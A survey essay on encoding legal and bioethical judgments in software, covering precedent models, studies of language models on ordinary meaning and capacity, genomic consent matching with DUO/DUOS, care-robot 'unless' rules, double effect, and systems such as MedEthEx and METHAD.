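Lawyers often apply a term without defining it, by comparing the new case with decided ones. HYPO and its successor CATO, two programs for American trade secret law, represent each case as a set of factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. In *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), for example, a case called *Yokana* consists of three factors. CATO has thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). HYPO generates arguments in three steps: one side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first side rebuts.

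HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides. John Horty's models of precedent go further and define when past cases leave a court no choice. In the result model, a precedent binds if every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong for the side that won. The reason model also uses the reason that the earlier court gave. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) accordingly writes a precedent as three items: the facts, the reason and the outcome. An invented ruling on capacity could look like this:

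```
For capacity:       E  explains the treatment in her own words
                    S  keeps to the same choice for two days
Against capacity:   D  does not know the date
                    N  denies that she is ill

Precedent:   facts    E, S, D
             reason   E
             outcome  has capacity
```

The court found E sufficient to outweigh D. Later courts must not contradict that ranking.

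| Facts of the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| E, S | Has capacity | Has capacity |
| E, D | Open | Has capacity |
| E, S, D, N | Open | Open |

Under the reason model, the court cannot find incapacity in the case with E and D, because that would rank D above E. Under the result model, the court's stated reason in the precedent does not count. The precedent establishes only that E and S together outweigh D, so the court may decide the case either way. With N added, the court can distinguish the precedent under both models. If it finds incapacity because of N, then N outweighs E and S together, and a court must find that the next patient with only E and N lacks capacity.

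This approach handles open texture better than a definition does. A definition gives an answer even in cases its drafters never imagined, whereas precedents can leave a case with a new factor undecided, and the program can report that it is undecided. This works only if the encoder has included the new feature among the factors. If the encoder had left out N, the program would have treated the last case as identical to the precedent and reported that the patient has capacity.

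Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one past case requires a decision for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. Its logic therefore takes into account each case's date and court. For capacity, the shortage of precedents is probably a bigger problem, since doctors make most findings on the ward and publish no reasons. Where courts do give reasons, software can help collect them. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to read a ruling and mark whether the judge thought a vague concept applied. Even with plenty of cases, somebody has to judge whether a halting, half-correct explanation counts as E.

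### Asking a language model

An institution could also skip definitions and factors and ask a language model whether the term applies to the facts. Some judges have tried this. In an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline, the US federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that the word has several plausible meanings, and that a judge would ordinarily compare them and justify choosing one.

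In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer such questions consistently. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance scenarios, each of which depended on the meaning of a term such as "accessory", and asked whether the policy covered the loss. They worded each question in nine ways that should not affect the judgment, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same judgment under at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios.

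The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 lay people, because "ordinary meaning" depends on how the public understands a word. With the best wording, and a threshold fitted to the human answers, GPT-4's output predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and the policy covered a sudden flow of water. GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the lay people favoured it.

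These results probably exaggerate the weakness of current models. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages and read off only the first word of the answer. They also included wordings that confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, although they still give some implausible answers. A party to a dispute could still reword the question until the model gives the answer that party wants.

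Rewording also had a large effect in medicine. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three models 44 invented cases about patient autonomy and compared their yes-or-no answers with the majority view of five physicians. The models matched the majority in 22 to 27 cases, with a Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then revised the prompts until agreement stopped improving, and kappa rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. They report no test of the revised prompts on new cases, so some of the gain may be specific to these 44.

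One of their examples shows where such a gain can come from. A teacher has brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini was asked whether the surgeon could proceed, and it answered yes because the operation was in the girl's interest. It answered no when the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which included the legal issue it had missed.

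Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of legal capacity judgments in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*. They used the real files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital board of three specialists. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each received an anonymised summary of each case and the relevant articles of the civil code, and had to choose one of five outcomes, from no guardianship to full guardianship. Their agreement with the board's recommendations, measured by kappa, was 0.60 to 0.73. The best accuracy was 86.3%, although always answering "full guardianship for mental disorder" would have scored 65.8%. When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, the models gave the same answers in 94% to 97% of cases. The researchers used the same prompt both times,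 so the test did not show whether rewording the prompt would change the answers. Only 67 of the 234 people had a score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, so the cut-off rule could not have been applied to most of them.

The models did badly on 27 people for whom the board had recommended guardianship on grounds of age, disability or serious illness, which the law allows only at the person's own request. They identified about 30% of these cases and mostly chose full guardianship for the rest, which would have restricted the person's freedom more than the board thought necessary. The summaries didn't record whether the person had requested guardianship, and the prompt required the models to choose a single category. A logical rule with the condition `requested_guardianship(x)` would at least have shown that this fact was missing.

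Specialists had also written the summaries, so they had already turned a messy file into relevant findings such as "impaired insight and judgment". This preparation can greatly affect how well models perform. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* compared several models' treatment decisions with those of a hospital's heart team for 80 patients with a narrowed heart valve. Agreement (kappa) was at most 0.22 when the models were given the original medical reports, but reached 0.63 with human-written summaries and extra information from clinical guidelines.

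Some disagreement between models and clinicians arises because the terms are vague. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthetists graded the fitness of 20 invented surgical patients. Four models matched the most common human grade in 15 to 18 cases, and the mismatches clustered in cases where the anaesthetists had no strong consensus. A model's single answer doesn't show this disagreement among clinicians, so a hospital would need to measure it to know which cases to send to a person.

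Models seem more useful as a second opinion, since they make different mistakes than clinicians do. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the best two of ten models rated 72% of psychiatric items correctly, which put them at the 64th percentile of 108 early-career clinicians. The clinicians tended to find symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often marked an item as impossible to assess.

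### When statistics supply the facts

In a hybrid system, a classifier or language model determines which predicates hold, and a logic program draws the conclusion. The user can then see that the program concluded that a person lacked capacity because `can_use_or_weigh` was set to false, and can dispute that value.

A formal proof is only as reliable as the classifications it starts from. Suppose a rule has five conditions and the classifier is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will be right about all five only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy on each.

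Errors are rarely independent, since one misleading summary can distort several predicates. The probability that all five are right ranges from 75%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if all five always occur together. Overlapping errors affect fewer cases but are harder to catch, because the wrong findings support one another.

A wrong predicate doesn't always change the conclusion, and the structure of the rule determines which people the system misjudges most often. Under section 3, a person lacks capacity if any one of four abilities is missing. If the system judged each ability with 95% accuracy, it would wrongly declare about 185 of every 1,000 capable patients incapable (1 − 0.95⁴). It would wrongly find capacity in only about 43 of every 1,000 patients who lack exactly one ability.

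This is the wrong way round for a law that presumes capacity. The designer could require stronger evidence before the classifier marks an ability as missing. If it then correctly identified 99% of present abilities but only 85% of absent ones, it would wrongly declare about 39 of the 1,000 capable patients incapable and about 146 of the others capable. The logic can't determine which setting is better, because that depends on how bad each mistake is. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor who judges the four abilities separately, although she can go back to the patient when the result looks odd.

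*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests a more modest role for the logic. Even where no formula captures a vague term, software can check that an argument addresses every required factor, in the right order, with valid steps between them. For example, it could reject a capacity report that doesn't name the missing ability. This check needs no classifier for the abilities, but a well-organised report would pass even if its judgment were bad.

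### Can a rule settle its own application?

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no rule can make judgment unnecessary. By his argument, splitting "appreciation" into ever smaller conditions would still leave someone to judge whether each condition is met. A rule for applying "vehicle" consists of more words, which someone also has to apply, and almost any behaviour can count as following the rule under some interpretation.

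Saul Kripke illustrated the argument in 1982 with an addition problem. His example is someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they equally fit "quaddition", which gives the same results for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Kripke asks what makes 125, and not 5, the right answer for her to 68 + 57. Her past answers don't settle this, and neither does any rule she recites, because the same question arises about the words in the rule.

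Writing a rule as code doesn't remove this doubt. A computer running an addition program outputs 125, but machines can malfunction and programmers can make mistakes. Whether an output of 5 would be an error depends on what people meant the program to compute. Likewise, a classifier for `can_use_or_weigh` always returns a value, but its code doesn't establish that the value is correct.

The common reply to Wittgenstein's argument is that shared practice settles how a word applies, which no rule can do. People with similar training apply a word in similar ways and correct those who don't, without interpreting a rule each time. Philosophers dispute whether this refutes the sceptic or concedes the point, but shared practice seems to be enough for most cases in law and medicine. A park keeper can stop a car at the gate without a theory of meaning, and the five physicians in the study by Mugu and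 colleagues mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.77. Where practice is divided, as in some of the anaesthetists' cases, another rule would not show who had been right, and someone with authority has to decide.

The argument therefore gives no special reason to distrust machines, since doctors depend on practice too, but it does affect how people should check them. A classifier trained on doctors' past findings picks up part of their practice, but many patterns fit those findings, just as addition and quaddition fit the same past sums. The differences may appear only with a new kind of patient. Colleagues can correct doctors who misjudge such a patient, and a hospital can arrange similar correction for a classifier by having clinicians regularly assess a sample of its cases without seeing its output. If they see the output first, they may simply adopt it, and their agreement is then no evidence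 that either they or the machine applied "capacity" correctly.

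## Encoding research consent, care duties and double effect

"Capacity" is among the hardest medical terms to encode, but other parts of bioethics already look much more like rules. A consent form lists what scientists may do with a participant's data, carers' duties are often stated with their exceptions, and Catholic moral theology long ago set out four conditions for when an act with harmful side effects is permissible.

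### Limits on the reuse of genomic data

People who give DNA to a study usually agree to some later uses of their data and rule out others. When another researcher wants the data, a data access committee compares the request with those limits. Most committees do this by hand, and they don't all interpret the same words alike. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) reports that some committees interpreted a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others interpreted it as excluding anyone with a commercial purpose.

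The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a standard vocabulary for consent limits that the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health approved in 2019. Its permission terms name the allowed area of research, and its modifiers add limits or requirements, such as "not-for-profit use only". The main permissions form a hierarchy. General research use includes health, medical or biomedical research, which includes research on a specific disease. DUO takes disease names from a separate ontology, in which melanoma is a kind of cancer.

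The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built software called the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), which uses the hierarchy to compare a request r with a dataset d. In simplified form:

```
match(r, d)  IF   purpose(r) is the same as permission(d), or narrower
             AND  r meets every modifier on d
```

| Limit on the dataset | Request | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| General research use | Melanoma study | Yes |
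| Disease-specific: cancer | Melanoma study | Yes |
| Disease-specific: melanoma | Study of all cancers | No |
| Disease-specific: diabetes | Melanoma study | No |
| Health research, not-for-profit use only | Melanoma study by a drug company for profit | No |

Whoever registers a dataset chooses its terms, and researchers choose the terms for their requests. The program matches these terms without interpreting the consent form, so a researcher who tags an ancestry study as health research gets a match she shouldn't. NHGRI (2020), the genomics institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes DUOS screens where the committee checks whether the tags and the match are appropriate.

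### How DUOS compared with human committees

Cabili and colleagues, who built DUOS, tested it on selected Broad Institute datasets in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). They expressed all 52 research proposals and 118 of 123 consent limits (96%) in DUO terms. A person would still need to read the other five limits. The software's decisions agreed with the committee's in every case. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of requests compared as 51.

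Agreement on 51 requests is good evidence that the matching works, but it doesn't rule out occasional errors. A system that disagreed with the committee on 5% of requests would still have about a 7% chance of matching it on all 51 (0.95⁵¹). NHGRI's *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS* reports 95% agreement in a later pilot, in which two NIH committees ran new requests through DUOS alongside their usual review. More than 70 researchers then submitted requests through the system, and the institute began using it for controlled-access data on its cloud platform, AnVIL.

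The vocabulary also covers most existing consent limits outside the Broad Institute. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, fully translated 93% of 3,575 limits from an NIH database by hand. Another 3% fitted only in part. For example, a limit to "brain health and disease" is wider than the disease ontology's "brain disease". Of the 112 that did not fit at all, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing or smoking, and 40 named a mixed group of disorders. The researchers do not plan to extend DUO for these, partly because many come from consent forms written before broad data sharing was common.

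Translating an old consent form means interpreting it after the participant has signed it, which the researchers call an ethical risk. They recommend putting DUO terms into new consent forms, so that participants agree to the same terms the software will later apply. This is similar to drafting a statute in prose and code together, and neither approach helps with forms already signed or statutes already enacted.

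A language model could help read older consent forms. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool built on GPT-4.1 at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. It answers 21 questions about each form, such as whether the company may share data with outside researchers. The tool was 81.6% accurate on the first 438 forms. After the team revised the prompts, it was 92.1% accurate on 104 forms held back for the final test. At that rate, a form would contain between one and two wrong answers on average. The tool quotes the passage behind each answer, so a reviewer can catch many of these errors, but a wrong "yes" that the reviewer misses would release data against a participant's wishes.

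DUO's vocabulary is deliberately small. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues argue that languages which let users freely combine permissions, prohibitions and conditions lead to confusion and errors. *Getting your DUCs in a row*, which presents an alternative standard, objects that the consent codes from which DUO developed gave users no way to vary, elaborate or reverse a term. The small vocabulary seems the better choice for matching requests at scale, as long as limits that don't fit any term go to a committee instead of being coded as the nearest one.

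DUOS initially suggested decisions to the committee. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues planned to automate requests in stages, starting with datasets open to general research use, where a mistaken approval is least likely. Release notes by Cerrato (2025) mention a "rule automation" function for access requests, so DUOS apparently now automates at least part of the process.

### Care duties with "unless" clauses

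A care robot has to apply its norms while a person is in front of it, and the norms have to cover situations that no consent form lists. Townsend and colleagues developed a method for deriving such norms from principles, under the name SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). They start from a principle such as autonomy and ask what it requires of the robot in a particular task. They then look for situations in which another principle should change the response, and add an "unless" clause for each. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives their example of a robot that a user tells to open the curtains, together with an exception that was added later:

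```
WHEN    the user asks for the curtains to be opened
THEN    open them
UNLESS  the user is undressed
        IN WHICH CASE  do not open them, and tell the user why
UNLESS  the user is highly distressed
        IN WHICH CASE  open them
```

The first line follows from autonomy, and the first exception protects the user's privacy and dignity. The second exception again follows the user's wishes, presumably because refusing a very distressed person would do more harm than letting a passer-by see in.

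The word "unless" is harder to encode than it looks. Logicians often translate "p unless q" as "p or q". With two exceptions, an encoder might write "(open or undressed) and (open or distressed)". If the user is undressed but calm, the second bracket is true only if the robot opens the curtains, so the first exception has no effect. Writing "open or undressed or distressed" instead loses the second exception, because the robot may then leave the curtains closed for someone who is both undressed and distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* therefore treats the clauses as an ordered chain. Written out in full, the chain becomes two ordinary implications:

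```
asked AND (NOT undressed OR distressed)    →  open
asked AND undressed AND NOT distressed     →  NOT open, AND explain
```

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) argues on similar grounds that classical logic is enough for rules with this pattern. Each rule contains its own exceptions, so the program doesn't need priorities between rules. Here too, though, adding an exception means editing the rule.

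A request to close the curtains needs no such exceptions, since closing them protects an undressed user. But if the user undresses in front of open curtains without speaking, the rule above isn't triggered and the robot does nothing. The robot also has to detect that someone is undressed, probably with a bedroom camera, which itself threatens privacy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) accounts for this kind of problem by having developers adjust the robot's capabilities and rules together. If they can't find a stable combination, they should conclude that a compliant robot is not feasible.

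### Finding conflicting and redundant rules

Each rule may look reasonable by itself, so the faults often appear only in combination. Suppose a care home adds two rules to the curtain rule, r1:

```
r2:  WHEN the user asks for open curtains AND the room is overheated   THEN open them
r3:  WHEN the user asks for open curtains AND is highly distressed     THEN open them
```

A checker translates the rules into logic and searches for a situation that triggers a rule but leaves no way to obey all of them. Here it would find the case of a calm, undressed user in an overheated room, where r1 forbids opening the curtains and r2 requires it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a checker of the same name, calls this a "situational" conflict. The conflict would be "vacuous" if triggering a rule led to a violation in every situation.

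To test r3 for redundancy, the checker looks for behaviour that r1 and r2 allow but r3 forbids. Such behaviour would have to involve a distressed user who asks for open curtains and doesn't get them. Since r1 already excludes that, r3 is redundant and the care home can delete it. LEGOS-SLEEC also detects rules so restrictive that the robot cannot do something useful, and sets of rules so weak that they permit something undesirable. The test for weak rules would catch the case of a user undressing at an open window, but only if someone had listed that as undesirable.

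In a more realistic case, *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applied the tool to rules for monitoring a patient's vital signs. It found a conflict when the patient switches to a consent profile that allows only partial tracking while the system is tracking her outdoors. The new consent requires the system to stop, but the monitoring goal requires it to continue, so the controller gets stuck. The designers could easily have missed this, because both rules work well unless the patient changes her consent during outdoor tracking.

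The checker doesn't determine which rule should give way. In the tracking case, the law suggests an answer because people can withdraw consent to a health intervention at any time. In the overheated room, the care home has to decide whether heat or exposure is worse for the user, though turning on a fan might be better. Software can then enforce the corrected rules while the robot runs, an approach that *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) develops.

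### The doctrine of double effect

A doctor gives a dying patient morphine for severe pain and foresees that the dose may shorten his life. The doctrine of double effect permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
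4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one.

Martin Bentzen and Felix Lindner formalise such conditions with causal models. A model contains the possible actions, their consequences, the mechanisms that connect them, and a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is. They define causation with a "but-for" test, in which x causes y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) gives the example of someone who presses a light switch to read. If "press" is changed to false in the model, she can't read, so pressing the switch is a cause of her being able to read.

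The same approach underlies a program called HERA. As *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) sets out its formulas, the third condition fails if something with a negative value causes something with a positive value. The fourth requires the values of all the consequences to add up to more than zero. For the morphine case, an encoder could enter:

```
relief        happens if  morphine        value +5
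death_sooner  happens if  morphine        value -3
morphine                                  value  0
```

To check the third condition, the program sets `death_sooner` to false and leaves everything else unchanged. The patient still gets relief, because relief depends only on the morphine, so his death is not the means. The values add up to +2, so the fourth condition holds too. If a doctor instead injects a poison that relieves pain only by killing the patient, there is no relief without the death, so the act fails the third condition even with the same values.

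| Condition | Morphine to relieve pain | Same dose, given because the doctor wants him dead | Poison to end the pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act not wrong in itself | Met | Met | Met, if the act is "give an injection" |
| 2. Bad effect not intended | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Bad effect not the means | Met | Met | Not met |
| 4. Sufficient reason | Met | Met | Met, with these values |

The two doctors who give morphine differ only on the second condition. The drug, the dose, the mechanisms and the values are identical, so no calculation on the causal model can distinguish the doctors. The program needs a separate list of what each doctor intends.

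Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises several versions of the doctrine, up to a "doctrine of triple effect", in a modal logic with operators for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. They propose using it either to build a machine that complies with the doctrine or to check an existing one. The check can work on a program that plans by searching for ways to reach stated goals, because those goals are recorded. A hospital has no such record of a doctor's intentions. It could compare the doses with the patient's pain scores, since someone who only wants to relieve pain has no reason to raise the dose once the pain has gone. That would be useful evidence, but it would not reveal the intention of a doctor who gave an appropriate dose and hoped the patient would die.

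The but-for test can also give the wrong result when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a doctor gives a massive overdose of morphine that first sedates the patient and then kills him. Either the sedation or the death is enough to relieve the pain. If the program removes the death, the sedation still relieves the pain, so the overdose passes the third condition even if the doctor meant to relieve it by killing the patient. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) develops a more refined account of causation for such cases, which it calls overdetermination. It also recommends encoding what an action physically does and deriving the deaths from that. For morphine, this would mean one rule from the dose to slower breathing and another from slower breathing to death.

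Even with a better account of causation, whether the fourth condition is met depends on the numbers the encoder assigns. If the encoder had valued the lost days at −6 instead of −3, the program would have forbidden the morphine. Like proportionality in war, the doctrine requires a sufficient reason but provides no scale for measuring it.

### Do these rules capture only procedure?

Critics in the tradition of care ethics would say that all three encodings leave out attention to the particular person and the relationship with her, which matter most in clinical ethics. Suppose the undressed woman has lived in the care home for two years, and her nurse knows that her husband waves from the car park every day at four. The nurse hands her a dressing gown and opens the curtains. The robot can only open the curtains or politely refuse, so it correctly follows its rule and refuses, and the woman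 misses her husband. An encoder could add the dressing gown as an option afterwards, but the nurse saw the need for it because she knew this woman.

Members of access committees have a similar worry. Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, interviewed 17 members in seven countries. The members welcomed software that would flag missing documents, verify researchers' identities and check requests against consent terms, but all of them rejected full automation. One reason they gave was the context of requests. In an international survey of committee members, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 86% named record keeping and auditability as a benefit of such software, and 71% named consistency.

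The DUOS results partly answer this objection. The committees could consider any details they liked, yet they nearly always reached the same decision as a program that considered only the tags. Context therefore seems rarely to have changed the outcome, at least for those requests. Following a procedure also has moral value in itself here. Participants in a study from the 1990s usually can't be consulted about each new request, so respecting them largely means keeping to what they agreed to. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues also argue that, in fairness, researchers with equivalent requests should get the same answer.

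This reply has limits even for data access. The software checks whether the proposed use fits the consent, while committees must also establish whether the researcher is qualified and the project has the necessary approvals. People disagree about whether committees should also consider a project's social value and the risks to the communities that the data describe. If they should but mostly don't, software that agrees with them reproduces their omission. A high rate of agreement can also hide the cases the critics care about. If one request in fifty would harm a community in a way that DUO has no term for, a program that missed all of them could still agree with a perfect committee 98% of the time.

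The evidence does not cover bedside care. Rules suit a committee's work because the committee deals with a fixed document and the person concerned is absent. The woman at the window is present, so someone can ask her why she wants the curtains open.

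## Encoding the weighing of bioethical principles

The care home's "unless" clauses each settle one conflict, such as privacy against autonomy. Hospital ethics committees deal with conflicts that nobody has settled beforehand. Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are not ranked, so anyone encoding them in a program to advise on such conflicts has to supply a ranking. Researchers have tried learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts, learning numerical weights from textbook cases, and deriving limits on action from the form that reasons must have.

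### MedEthEx and the learning of a rule

In 2006, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen described MedEthEx, a prototype that advises on a single dilemma. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help, a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Someone first scores both options on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Suppose a man refuses antibiotics that would save his life because he has an irrational fear of injections. Challenging him scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting scores −2, −2 and +1, with only +1 for autonomy because the decision is partly the product of fear. The program subtracts the scores for accepting from those for challenging, which gives 4, 4 and −2. Four simplified cases show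 how it learns from such differences:

| Case | Non-maleficence (n) | Beneficence (b) | Autonomy (a) | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Man with a fear of injections refuses life-saving antibiotics | 4 | 4 | −2 | Challenge |
| 2. Clear-headed Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving transfusion | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| 3. Confused patient refuses a cream for a mild itch | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
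| 4. Depressed patient refuses physiotherapy that would let her walk again | 0 | 4 | −2 | Challenge |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The positive examples are the cases where ethicists would challenge the refusal.

1. The search starts with the most general rule, "always challenge", which is right about cases 1 and 4 and wrong about cases 2 and 3.
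2. The program adds conditions until the wrong cases drop out. The condition a ≥ −2 excludes the Jehovah's Witness, and n ≥ 1 excludes the patient with the itch.
3. The narrowed rule still covers case 1 but has lost case 4, where n is 0. The program keeps it and looks for a second rule, which it finds with b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2.
4. It stops, because the two rules together cover both positive cases and neither negative one.

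```
challenge  IF   (n >= 1  AND  a >= -2)
           OR   (b >= 3  AND  a >= -2)
```

The principle the Andersons' system discovered is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or give up a great benefit. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also report this as the principle the system discovered. The possible scores allow only 18 distinct cases of the dilemma. The Andersons and Armen trained the program on four of them and reported that the learned rule gave the correct answer in the other 14.

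With so few cases, they could also have asked ethicists about all 18 and stored the answers in a table. The rule has the advantage that people can read it and argue with it, but parts of it may come from the search method. None of the four cases above involves mild harm, so any threshold for n from 1 to 4 would fit them equally well. The program selects 1 because it looks for the most general rule that fits. No verdict in this small training set determines the "any harm" threshold, though a single extra case would settle it.

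Much of the ethical judgment also happens in the scoring, before the program starts. Whoever enters −2 or −3 for autonomy has already judged whether the patient is deciding freely and competently, which is usually the hardest question at the bedside.

### GenEth and the test against ethicists

The Andersons then built GenEth, which helps an ethicist develop such principles for other dilemmas without starting from a fixed list of duties. The ethicist describes a case, names its morally relevant features and states which action is right. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale. This helps somewhat with exceptions that nobody has written down, but only once somebody has entered a case that produces the contradiction.

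The Andersons tested the resulting principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas, including medical treatment and reminders to take medication. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. That is a good result, though one of the five was the project's own ethicist. The ethicists must also have disagreed with each other on at least one question, because there were 17 mismatches, and if all five had always answered alike, the number would be a multiple of five.

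### Can verdicts show what ought to be done?

Testing a system by its agreement with ethicists assumes that the ethicists are right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object that learning from human judgments means trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". The fact that ethicists judge a refusal acceptable does not by itself establish what the doctor ought to do. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "machines ought to follow ethicists' judgments", which training data cannot justify.

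The Andersons can draw an answer from W. D. Ross, whose prima facie duties their method follows. Ross compared the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the observations on which natural science relies. On this view, a verdict is evidence of what is right, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, and drawing a conclusion from such evidence is not a fallacy. The reply seems sound as far as it goes, but it shifts the dispute to how reliable the verdicts are.

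The critics have some evidence on that question. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which professional philosophers' judgments were as vulnerable as lay people's to irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases. Hooker and Kim had relied on weaker support, a review of whether ethicists behave as they say people should, which they admit does not study ethicists' intuitions directly. Someone encoding the principles can reduce order effects fairly easily by showing the cases to several ethicists in different orders and discarding any verdict that changes, but this won't remove a bias that all the ethicists share.

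The Andersons also limit the problem by having their system learn only from cases on which ethicists agree, and they hold that machines should not decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This objection matters much more for a robot alone with a patient at night than for an adviser like MedEthEx, which can report that ethicists disagree and leave the decision to the health worker.

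### METHAD and the learning of weights

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, wanted a program that could advise on many kinds of dilemma. They considered logical rules but rejected them, arguing that clinical ethics needs finer distinctions than true and false, and that so many factors interact in a typical case that the rules would become long and convoluted. MedEthEx's inequalities handle degrees easily, which weakens the first objection. The second is more serious, since METHAD, the program they built, requires twenty items of information about each case.

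The program's inputs include the patient's current health, the likely gains and losses in life expectancy and quality of life, and the probability of each. A slider records whether the patient cares more about living longer or living better. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's decision-making capacity on a four-level scale. If capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well an advance directive fits the situation, or how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

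METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which people have assigned a meaning to every node. It has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. At each step, each node multiplies the values of the nodes that influence it by the connection weights, adds the results and uses an S-shaped function to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. The output node's value then measures the strength of support for the proposed treatment, and a value of 0.5 or more counts as approval.

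A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose results come closest to the correct answers, combines them into new sets, occasionally changes a weight at random, and repeats. The team collected 69 cases from seven books on medical ethics and used the books' solutions as the correct answers. Where a book didn't suggest a solution, the team's own ethicists specified what an ethics committee would most likely decide.

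The team divided the cases into training and test sets in three ways and trained ten models on each division. The output differed from the correct answer by an average of 0.11 for training cases and 0.23 for test cases. METHAD was on the same side of 0.5 as the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Accuracy on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
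| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The figures for individual case types are very uncertain, since each test set contained only one of the three mental health cases. Giving each case a single label also hides disagreement. A label of 0.6 might mean that everybody mildly favours an operation, or that six ethicists strongly favour it and four strongly oppose it. A hospital would want to know which, and the team could find out by collecting several independent verdicts on each case. At this stage, that would probably be more useful than another hundred cases with one label each.

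### The competent patient who refuses

In one of the team's published examples, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The user enters a very large expected benefit, minimal risks, full capacity and the refusal. In the first steps of the calculation, the medical benefit raises the output sharply. The patient's capacity then lowers it through the autonomy node, and METHAD finally recommends that the doctors not intervene.

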